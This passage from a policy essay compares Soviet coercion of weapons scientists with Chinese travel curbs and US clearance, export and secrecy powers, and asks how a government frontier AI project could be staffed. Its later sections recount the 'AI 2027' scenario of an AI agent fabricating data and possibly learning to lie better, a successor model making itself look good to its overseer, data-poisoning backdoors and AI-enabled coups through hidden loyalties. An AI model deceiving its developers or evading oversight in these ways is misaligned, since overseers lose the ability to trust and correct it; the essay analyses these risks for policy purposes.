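The engineers and builders mostly delivered what Stalin had asked for, but he had asked for the wrong thing, and his request stayed in force even after he died. Zaloga blames the mistake on Stalin's poor grasp of military technology. Fear may have made it harder to tell him he was wrong, though there is no record of anyone wanting to. The atomic project ran less risk of this kind of mistake because the Americans had already shown that its main goal was worth having. It also had rival teams, whereas Sergey Beria used his father's influence to close down competing missile projects.

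### Korolev in and out of prison

Long-range rockets were a greater success. A government decree of 13 May 1946 set up another special committee, under Malenkov, whom Nikolai Bulganin replaced in 1947. The decree also forbade other agencies to take back specialists who were working on rockets. According to the Wilson Center's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*, the committee's work led to the R-7 intercontinental missile of 1957. But Artemov notes that plans for other weapons, unlike those for the atomic project, had to fit into the national economic plan. Артёмов says that the rocket programme used the atomic project's methods only in part. The rocket programme therefore succeeded with somewhat weaker powers, but it took longer.

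Prewar rocketry is a more revealing case. Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, describes how the political police broke up the country's main rocket institute in 1937 and 1938. They arrested its director and Georgy Langemak, who had designed the army's very successful rocket artillery. Langemak did not survive. Sergei Korolev, who was building a rocket-powered aircraft, received ten years' forced labour. One source gives the charge as "criminal lack of results".

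Korolev later worked in a sharashka, where prisoners designed booster rockets to help ordinary aircraft take off and manoeuvre. The authorities released him in the summer of 1944. That autumn Soviet engineers examined pieces of a German V-2, a long-range missile 15 or 20 times more powerful than any liquid-fuelled rocket they had built. In 1946 Korolev became chief designer of long-range missiles. His team tested an improved copy of the V-2 in 1948 and a longer-range missile of its own in 1949.

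So the same man did minor work as a prisoner and major work as a free employee. This is better evidence against prison research than the record of Laboratory B, but by 1946 he also had far more money and a German example to follow. Harrison thinks the arrests significantly delayed Soviet rocket aircraft, but doubts that Korolev and his colleagues would have built long-range missiles before the war even without the arrests.

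Harrison also ranks what the Soviet Union got from Germany, putting the knowledge that a large missile was possible first, the captured rockets and documents second, and the German specialists last. The Soviet Union already had rocket engineers, but none of them had imagined anything like the V-2.

The state also wasted the Germans' abilities. In October 1946 it deported them without warning, and the group that worked on long-range rockets, about 150 people, ended up on an island in the upper Volga. The minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had told their leader, Helmut Gröttrup, that he would be in command, but officials kept the group away from the real programme and did not tell its members when they could go home. They had built the V-2 as a close team, but surveillance and unequal privileges destroyed the trust between them. Korolev, who had lost six years as a prisoner, would not work with them.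 Riehl's group at Elektrostal had been tricked into coming too, but it had an urgent job that it already knew how to do. The rocket engineers' skill lay largely in working together, and the state could not obtain that by deporting them.

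## How China and the United States can restrict AI researchers today

No government is known to draft AI researchers as the Soviet Union drafted physicists, or to keep them on an island as it kept Gröttrup's rocket engineers. China and the United States have narrower powers. China increasingly decides whether its leading AI researchers may go abroad. The American government has more control over what researchers may see than over where they go.

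### Travel limits at Chinese AI companies

China restricted travel by some specialists long before it worried about losing AI staff. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* includes nuclear scientists, senior researchers at public institutions and top executives of state-owned companies among these specialists.

China's travel limits on people at private AI companies seem to have begun as advice. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* reports that in 2025 they would file a travel plan and might get a phone call, but did not need permission. It also reports that High-Flyer, the parent company of the AI developer DeepSeek, was informally holding some DeepSeek executives' passports in December 2025. AI Tool Briefing is a minor site, so this is weak evidence. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*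 dates the start of the controls at DeepSeek to early 2026. The dates may differ because the arrangement was informal.

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that Chinese government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign travel by people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important, including employees of firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Next Web adds that top engineers and researchers were being asked to hand their passports to their employers. Startup founders were reportedly covered too, but heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* notes that it was unclear how widely the measures applied within the industry.

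On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the limits now extended to some families. According to a summary of the report by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and semiconductors needed approval even for a short trip. The rule was not a complete ban on travel, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction. The Ukrainian site InternetUA adds that, according to two of Bloomberg's sources, agencies had already told several specialists about the family rule. Officials planned to add more people to the list over time.

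Nearly all of this comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Dozens of outlets repeated the story, but mostly from the same few sources. The reports are still believable, because the second added detail to the first and the government was openly tightening its border rules over the same months.

Bloomberg also suggested that the policy may force ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's argument about workers who expect coercion. A doctoral student who hopes to work abroad now has a reason to leave before anyone considers them strategically important. The policy could therefore keep today's leading researchers in China but lead some future ones to leave.

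### The exit rules of September 2026

The public part of the Chinese system is a regulation that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2026 and brought into force on 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes two kinds of exit ban:

- Officials can stop a citizen who committed crimes abroad that endangered national security from leaving again for six months to three years after returning.
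- They can also stop a citizen who breaks the rules on importing or exporting technology, if this endangers industrial or technological security.

Chinese authorities need not tell a person about an exit ban if doing so could affect national security or an investigation, according to the Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). The person could therefore first learn of the ban at the airport.

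The rules worried many people who had nothing to do with technology. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident who felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September. The Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion, replied that the measures targeted illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

On paper, this regulation applies to AI engineers only if they break a rule. The approvals that Bloomberg described are broader in that they also cover people who have done nothing wrong. But the two could overlap if officials decided that engineers who take jobs abroad are exporting technology in their heads. It is too early to know whether officials will decide that.

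The Manus case probably explains much of the government's concern. Manus was an AI startup with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion, but China blocked the purchase in April 2026. AIBlogX's *China's Tightening Grip*, another weak source, reports that the authorities barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China during an investigation. If that is right, the travel ban resembles Kapitsa's detention in 1934, though there is no report that the founders then had to work for the state.

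China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 could go further. Once the state has declared a mobilisation, it can call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for tasks such as supporting military operations. These tasks may not include research on AI models, and nothing suggests officials have tried to use the law this way.

### American security clearances

In the United States, the main tool is the security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group, examined clearances in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025). A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Many of these clearances are open only to American citizens, which excludes a large share of the AI specialists who live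 in the country. Past drug use can also disqualify applicants or deter them from applying, which LawAI thinks matters particularly in Silicon Valley.

American officials have less freedom to make exceptions than the Soviet project's leaders, who overlooked Khariton's family background. LawAI recommends giving American officials more freedom, including through temporary clearances and waivers for past drug use.

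A clearance also restricts the person who gets it. Holders promise never to disclose what they learn, and under a 2017 directive they generally need their agency's approval for private trips abroad. Some Chinese AI staff reportedly now face a similar travel restriction, but Americans apply for their clearances and can give them up. The usual penalty for an unapproved trip is losing the clearance, and often the job.

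### Foreign nationals and export controls

American export controls apply inside the country too. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, and the company may need a licence. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose.

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US export-control directive to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm called it an escalation in the use of export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts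 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

For those eighteen days, Anthropic's foreign researchers were a little like Vitaly Ginzburg, who lost access to his own notes on fusion, because some of them had presumably helped build the models they could no longer use. But the government did not stop them from leaving their jobs or the country. It was pushing foreigners away from the work, the opposite of what the Soviet Union did with its German specialists.

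Visas also give US employers some power over foreign researchers who want to stay in the country. A holder of an H-1B, the common visa for skilled workers, usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave, although a well-known AI researcher would rarely need that long to find work.

### Secrecy orders

The US government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. It therefore cannot simply classify a discovery that a private company made with its own money.

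One exception is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When somebody applies for a patent, a defence agency can ask the Patent Office to forbid the applicant to disclose the invention. The order lasts a year and can be renewed. The inventor can claim compensation, but anyone who breaks the order can be imprisoned for up to two years. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had such an order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests. In the early 1980s the NSA asked academic cryptographers to send it their papers voluntarily before publication.

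Secrecy orders would do little to control a frontier AI company, because they apply to patent applications, and a company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets doesn't file patent applications for them. The Atomic Energy Act is stricter about nuclear weapons. It makes information about their design secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

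### Why Washington could not issue mobilisation orders

An American president's mobilisation order for a civilian researcher would conflict with the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in practice made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit, and it would also have struck down a law like the Soviet edict of 1940.

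The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other business, but it expressly excludes employment contracts. Washington could try to order an AI company to put a government project first, but the company's researchers could still resign.

This protection does not cover military conscription, which the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 is not involuntary servitude. During the Second World War, the army assigned drafted soldiers with scientific training to Los Alamos, and from 1950 until the draft ended in 1973, the government drafted doctors to work as doctors. It could conceivably draft machine-learning engineers too, but Congress would have to pass a new law, and it might not pass one. Even in wartime, Congress never enacted the law on compulsory civilian service that Roosevelt requested in 1944.

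### Bringing in specialists during a crisis

LawAI considered a smaller problem than staffing a whole project. The government might need outside experts within days if an AI system escaped its developers' control or a hostile state stole a powerful model. Most people with the right skills work for companies, universities and non-profits, and even the faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months.

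Each of the three most promising routes has a drawback:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an outside employer can lend the government a member of staff and share the cost, but for-profit companies are not eligible. This rules out the frontier AI companies.
- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from the private sector, but these people may not do work that regular employees already do.
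- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work but offer no way to share the cost with the person's employer, so a specialist might have to take a very large pay cut.

Conflict-of-interest rules make this harder, because AI researchers often own shares or options in their employers, and few would sell them to spend a few weeks in government. LawAI also expects companies to resist lending people when they are most valuable. Soviet factory managers similarly resisted the atomic project's recruiters, even though they could go to prison.

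LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps of experts who would get security clearances in advance, train together and serve for short periods, with the kind of job protection military reservists have. LawAI also suggests contracts that keep experts on call, a new hiring authority and a faster clearance process. All of these rely on volunteers. Enough experts may volunteer in a crisis, when most would want to help, but not enough would volunteer for a long project they disliked.

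### The cryptography request of December 2026

In early December 2026 the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

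OpenAI had already restricted its own researchers. Faisal cites a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told them in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The instruction may have been a response to the NSA, but the timing alone does not prove it.

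In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks.

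They announced no pause and did not mention a team supervised by the NSA. They cited with approval the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, so they are less likely to have agreed to stop altogether, but they could still have limited the work to a few people.

The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had indeed asked the labs to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. It also reported that the government had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause. The companies' statement confirms that the findings exist and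 that access to them is restricted, but not what the NSA asked for.

If the press reports are right, the request resembles the secrecy between colleagues at Sarov quite closely. A small team that reports to a security agency is also a little like a laboratory with an authorised representative. But no one has reported a legal order, and the researchers could work on something else or resign. The companies had more reason to be nervous than the researchers did, because Anthropic had learned in June how quickly the government could make it withdraw a product. Even a polite request may have been hard for them to refuse.

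### Where AI researchers come from and what they earn

How much these powers matter depends on what alternatives a researcher has. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites data from the think tank MacroPolo showing that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. "Top-tier" means roughly the best 20 per cent, and MacroPolo counts researchers by where they took their first degree. The figures are based on papers from a 2022 conference, so they are out of date, and some of these people have since become American citizens. In the same data, 38 per cent of top-tier researchers at American institutions had Chinese first degrees and 37 per cent had American ones.

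An American project open only to cleared citizens would therefore exclude a large part of the field. China's problem is keeping researchers, since many of its graduates have found work abroad. This gives China a reason to limit travel, but many of the people it would most like to keep are already out of its reach.

Good figures on pay are harder to find, since companies seldom publish them and the most famous offers are not typical. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival look extravagant, and Meta disputed his account. The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year, so such a bonus would have equalled about 500 years of its top salary. In China, DeepSeek advertised research jobs in early 2025 at up to 1.54 million yuan a year, a little over $200,000.

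American researchers can also change employers easily. California does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, so someone can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. Researchers can join startups too, an option Soviet physicists did not have. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, said in an AI Frontiers interview that top engineers would go to work at a startup if they were told to live in rural North Dakota.

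### What resembles Soviet practice

The table compares the main Soviet instruments with what is known about AI researchers in December 2026.

| Soviet instrument | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Control of foreign travel | Approval for some leading staff and some families, by anonymous accounts; published exit bans for offences | Approval for people with clearances |
| Mobilisation order | None reported | None; a draft would need a new law |
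| Ban on quitting | None reported | Unconstitutional |
| Closed city | None reported | None |
| Security check | Little known | Long checks for classified work, mostly citizens only |
| Secrecy between colleagues | Little known | Normal in classified work; reportedly requested for cryptography |

The Chinese travel limits are the closest match to Soviet practice, especially the rule on families. A researcher whose spouse and children need permission to leave has a strong reason to come back from a conference, and the Soviet closed cities held families too. The authorities in the early atomic towns also took away people's passports, much as some Chinese employers hold them now.

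But a travel limit restricts a well-paid employee less than a mobilisation order would. The engineer at Alibaba chose the job, lives in an ordinary city and, as far as anyone has reported, can resign and join another Chinese company. Officials have limited where else in the world the engineer can work, but they did not assign the job. In that respect the engineer is better off than Sakharov was in 1948, when nobody asked for his consent, and closer to the Russian weapons scientists of the 1990s, who could leave their laboratories but had signed away the right to travel abroad.

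## Staffing a frontier AI project without volunteers

Engineers at Alibaba and OpenAI can still turn down a job with the state. A government that wanted its own frontier AI project (an organisation that builds the most capable AI models) would have to persuade such people, compel them or do without them. Several groups have proposed or imagined such a project since 2024, but they have mostly given more thought to chips and espionage than to researchers who refuse to join.

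### What the proposals assume about staff

The best-known proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress, wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every kind of thinking. It asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the project a "DX" rating, which puts a programme's orders ahead of other customers'. The recommendation does not mention researchers. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the method to the executive branch.

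The commission therefore seems to assume that a company's researchers will work on the project once the company has a contract. A DX rating would give an American project priority access to materials, similar to what the Soviet atomic project had, but it wouldn't oblige researchers to work on the project. Anyone who disliked the contract could join a competitor within days.

Harris and Harris (2025) considered staffing much more closely in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year interviewing over 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers. In their design, a government department supervises the project and private companies do the daily work, at new sites far from any city. Security officers investigate researchers' relatives and past travel, monitor their communications, and can inspect their personal phones and laptops. Harris and Harris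 accept that some researchers would refuse to live like this, but suspect that many of the best would come anyway because they see superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as "a calling rather than a job". They also say that the executive branch has tools for dealing with researchers who fail the security check, but the published version redacts them.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the American government has already taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make that less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should take control. Her design relies on technical staff who will report risks and, in an emergency, call for a pause.

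*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, describes the closest thing to a Soviet closed city. In the story, China's leader nationalises AI research in mid-2026, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a single group. The state builds a "Centralized Development Zone" beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a huge data centre and secure housing. The story mentions only in half a sentence that the researchers will eventually move there.

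Mid-2026 has passed, and nobody has reported a zone like this in the real China. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes AGI as a top priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning, with state-backed institutes in Beijing and elsewhere since 2020. Planning research centrally is very different from moving researchers to a closed site.

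### Which Soviet conditions hold for AI

The Soviet project had several advantages that made refusal difficult or success likely. The table shows how far they exist for AI now.

| Condition | Soviet project, 1945–53 | United States, 2026 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed borders | Yes | No | For some leading staff |
| A single employer | Yes | No | No |
| A patriotic cause fresh from war | Yes | No | No |
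| A design known to work | Yes, for the first bomb | For capability, so far | For capability, with American models to follow |
| A test that showed success | Yes | For capability only | For capability only |

A government could probably change the employer condition fastest. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and facilities that national defence needs. The president might use it to take over most of the computing power that large training runs require, though lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this. Researchers could still refuse to join the project, but they would have nowhere else in the country to build frontier models. An international project could get the same result by treaty if its members agreed to ban rival projects. Moving to another member country would then not help a researcher who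 wanted to continue the work outside the project.

This would be much milder than the Soviet monopoly. A researcher who lost the chance to train frontier models could still teach, start a company or live on savings, while a Soviet physicist depended on the state for food and housing as well as work. China may already be limiting researchers' options a little. Harris and Harris cite press reports that local officials phoned headhunters trying to recruit from DeepSeek and told them to stop.

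Governments can't easily recreate the patriotic feeling of 1945. Soviet physicists had just come through a German invasion and knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima. Kuiken argues for an American project because he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. Many researchers would agree with him, but that doesn't mean they would leave San Francisco to join the project. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at American frontier companies were born abroad. A serious attack or accident involving AI might change the mood quickly, and a government might then find more volunteers than it expected.

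Because a working design already existed, the Soviet project could use people who were good at making known technology work. AI companies have something similar. Insiders described a fairly simple recipe to Harris and Harris: use more computing power to build AI agents that can do AI research, then use those agents to build better ones. The parallel is even closer for a country some months behind, since it can watch what works for the leader. But the same insiders had only vague plans for controlling the result, and even their best plans needed several major breakthroughs, so there is no working design for control that anyone could steal.

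AI capability is also easy to test, because a model either solves a problem or fails, much as a bomb either explodes or doesn't. A project staffed partly by unwilling people might therefore well build very capable AI, but it would be much harder to tell whether that AI was safe to use.

### Alignment research and bad news

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its results can be hard to interpret. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, a system called Agent-3 sometimes fabricates data. Its developers train it to be honest and catch it fabricating less and less often, but they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Experts also disagree widely about how hard alignment is. When Harris and Harris asked 12 current or former frontier researchers how likely people were to lose control of a superintelligent AI, typical answers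 ranged from 10 to 80 per cent.

The Soviet project could accept Lev Landau's minimal effort because it mainly wanted correct calculations from him. An alignment researcher who did only the assigned work would be much less useful. A large part of the job is thinking of ways a reassuring result might be wrong, and a manager can't list these in advance. The manager also can't easily tell whether a researcher who reports no problems looked hard for them.

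The work also depends on people reporting failure. Soviet geologists faced charges for not finding rich uranium ores. A researcher who reports that a method of controlling AI does not work could likewise be punished for not finding a better one, though nobody yet knows whether one exists. At Chelyabinsk-40, doctors had to record radiation sickness under another name. A frightened safety team could hide problems without being ordered to, by choosing tests that it expected the model to pass.

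Forcing researchers to work on the project would also make their true warnings less believable. They would benefit from a pause, so their superiors could dismiss a warning as an excuse to stop work.

Selecting staff for loyalty might do as much damage as drafting them. In *AI 2027*, the American government requires security clearances at the leading company, which then sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety. The company worries that the safety sympathisers might become whistleblowers, but they are also the people most likely to tell the leadership that something is wrong. Earlier in the story, 140 capabilities researchers and only 10 alignment researchers know the full abilities of the company's newest model.

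Private companies have trouble with bad news too. Many insiders told Harris and Harris that they did not expect their leaders to act on signs that a model was deceiving people, especially under pressure to release it. Some wanted to share their worries with the government, but their employers would not let them. So a government project might be more honest than a company in a hurry, if its leaders wanted to know the risks.

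Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring technical teams to report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent reports could use something like CRITIC, the American system that carries intelligence warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposal also includes a separate dissent channel that would have to resolve each complaint, not just record it. A representative could speak for the complainant to keep their name secret.

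These are good ideas, but they would work worse in a closed town. A representative can't do much to hide the source of a complaint if only ten people could have made it. And if the project controls a researcher's house, school place and permission to travel, it has many ways to punish the researcher without breaking any whistleblower law.

### Does KB-11 prove otherwise?

Someone who favours a closed project could answer that KB-11 had fences, informers and secrecy between colleagues, and still did original work for many years. Its staff had good pay and excellent equipment, and most of them believed the country needed the weapon.

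This is strong evidence that confinement does not always kill original thought. It is weaker as an argument for confining people who have refused, because shared purpose largely motivated the scientists at Sarov. Sakharov is the best example of a recruit who came to believe in the project after joining. Landau's career showed that the state could not count on this happening.

The designers at KB-11 could also prove that an idea worked by detonating a bomb, as Altshuler's group did with its improved design. An alignment researcher might have to give warnings more like Sakharov's about fallout, and Khrushchev went ahead with the tests despite them.

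### The security case for confinement

People who want closed sites mostly worry about theft, which is a real danger. The trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Someone with full access could copy the file, and whoever got the copy would not need to repeat the training. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, describe five levels of protection for weights, the highest of which has to withstand state organisations with a thousand or more specialists. AI Frontiers reports that such an organisation could hack the computers, recruit insiders and tamper with hardware at the same time.

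Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that even the highest security level would not confine everyone. Most work at an AI company does not need direct access to the full model's weights, so the strictest rules could apply to small groups. A project might then find enough volunteers for the secure rooms without confining the rest of its staff.

Harris and Harris doubt, with good reason, that this is enough. Researchers told them that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. A government that wants to protect only the weights has to restrict a few people, but to protect ideas as well, it would have to restrict nearly everyone who does research, including what they say at parties. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement about how closed a project needs to be.

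The most obvious objection to confinement is that it takes away the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong. In the United States, courts would almost certainly block it for civilians who had not agreed to it. Confinement also raises practical objections, even for a government that did not mind taking away people's freedom.

Confinement at Los Alamos did not stop Klaus Fuchs, who had come willingly, from making the most useful leak of the 1940s. A researcher the state had forced to join would have an extra reason to leak or publish secrets. In *AI 2027*, one spy, who is not Chinese, gets through the American security clearances, and the government finds the spy only by wiretapping employees.

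The project would also have to worry about sabotage. A former Israeli cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American superweapon with a hidden foreign back door, which an enemy might plant by altering the training data. An unwilling employee could have access to that data every day. Inspectors at the Soviet plants could test a valve or measure the boron in graphite, but they still often mistook errors for sabotage. Deliberate damage would be harder to find in a neural network, and an innocent person could more easily be accused of it.

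Finally, researchers who expected to be confined might leave first. China's travel limits already give ambitious students a reason to leave early, and a plan for an American closed city would give foreign researchers a reason to leave the United States. A government could prevent this by closing the border before it announced anything, but it would then be holding many angry people who knew its secrets, including some it did not trust. Harris and Harris report that Chinese intelligence pressures researchers through relatives in China, so an American project might refuse many researchers with family there. If officials went further and treated Chinese descent itself as a risk, they would repeat the Soviet treatment of Jewish physics students and lose good people who had no family in China.

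### Pay, fixed terms, exit and a say over use

Milder offers would address some reasons for refusing better than others. Higher pay is the simplest, and a project run through private contractors could avoid the federal pay scale. Harris and Harris suggest letting investors earn returns from models that the project can safely sell, and employees could have a share too. Money would help persuade people who dislike the location or would lose valuable stock options. It would do less to persuade researchers who are already rich, just as Sakharov had little use for his salary in a town he could hardly leave.

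Staff would accept a remote site more readily if they were posted there for a fixed term. Soviet recruiters often broke promises of this kind, but staff could rely on them more in a country where a court could enforce them. Governments would still be tempted to extend the term just before an important training run, so the contract should specify what happens in that case.

A guaranteed exit is more valuable, but it is harder for a security agency to accept because the person leaves with the secrets. The project could require a period of unclassified work before people leave, as the Soviet Union did with its German specialists. AI methods change fast, so a period shorter than theirs, on full pay, might be enough, although some ideas would stay useful for longer.

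The right to leave would help the project's leaders as well. High-profile departures from OpenAI led Harris and Harris to suspect that the company had not given its safety researchers the computing power it had promised them. If several alignment researchers resigned from a government project in the same month, an oversight board would know to ask why. In a closed town, the same researchers might work less instead, and the board might never notice.

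None of this would satisfy researchers who object to what the government might do with the technology, because they would want a say over its use. Pyotr Kapitsa demanded a scientists' veto in 1945, but over how to build the bomb, not when to drop it. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or stop important steps, such as training a new model. Harris and Harris want the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to agree on major decisions.

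A government in a race with China might think this concedes too much. It would probably accept limits it could describe as safety rules more readily than a researcher's veto over military plans. But written limits on use and a right to resign would probably attract more of the reluctant alignment researchers than another large pay rise would, and they would cost much less than guards.

### When AI can do the research

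All of this assumes that the project needs the people who refuse, and it may need fewer of them every month. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

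Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and running the training, and research. AI took on engineering first, much of which is easy to check, and is now starting to take on research judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers choosing what to do next at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

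If this continues, a government that could not persuade a thousand researchers might manage with a few dozen willing ones and a lot of computing power. In *AI 2027*, the company's loss of staff to the clearance rules is "only somewhat costly" because AI already does so much of the work. A month later, most of its human staff can no longer contribute usefully. A state in this position would have little reason to build a closed city for reluctant experts. It could let them leave, though it would still want to stop them from disclosing what they know.

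This would remove one of the strongest arguments for drafting people, but it would be risky to assume that AI can replace every kind of researcher equally well. People can test an AI-written program by running it, but they have to trust an AI doing alignment research to look for faults in systems much like itself, and the research is supposed to justify that kind of trust. Later in the scenario, Agent-3 has to oversee a more capable successor that can make itself look good to Agent-3. The project would therefore need independent human alignment researchers for longer than it needed human programmers. Its leaders might not see this, because the automated safety team would be faster and would never resign.

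### The check that staff provide

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that replacing staff with AI would also remove a limit on the people in command. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, work slowly or tell others what is happening. AI could do these people's jobs without ever refusing. Leaders could make it loyal to themselves, someone could build a hidden loyalty into it, or a very small group might have the only access to the most powerful systems. Harris and Harris have the same worry about a national project. They think automated research could leave a few people, or even one, in control of a laboratory's most advanced work.

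Employees have often been a poor check. Soviet scientists built a nuclear arsenal for Stalin, and hardly any of them refused. They did not stop the use of convict labour or the poisoning of the Techa river, and Sakharov could not stop a test. But they had some power because Beria needed them. They could protect colleagues such as Altshuler, and probably modern physics as well, though they could not decide what the state did with the bomb. People whom AI can replace would lose even this limited power.

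AI might also be a better check on leaders than frightened employees. Developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, and it would have no family to threaten. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to do this and to let outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties. This could work very well, but only if the alignment research is good and the people in command can't quietly retrain the model. A leader planning to seize power would have a motive to retrain it and, in a secret project, probably the access to do so.

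Others would say that courts, legislatures, the army and rival companies would still restrain a project's leaders. That depends largely on the project's form, because a government that had taken over everyone else's computing power would have removed the rival companies. Harris and Harris argue instead that concentrated power would be less dangerous in an American project with imperfect checks than in a Chinese project under Xi Jinping, which they think would have no real checks. That may be a reason to want an American project to finish first, but it leaves open who would restrain its leaders afterwards.

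Reluctant researchers therefore have the most bargaining power before a project begins, while it still needs them to build the systems that could replace them. If they want independent inspection of the models, protection for whistleblowers or limits on how the government uses the technology, they would do best to ask for these to be written into law before they join.
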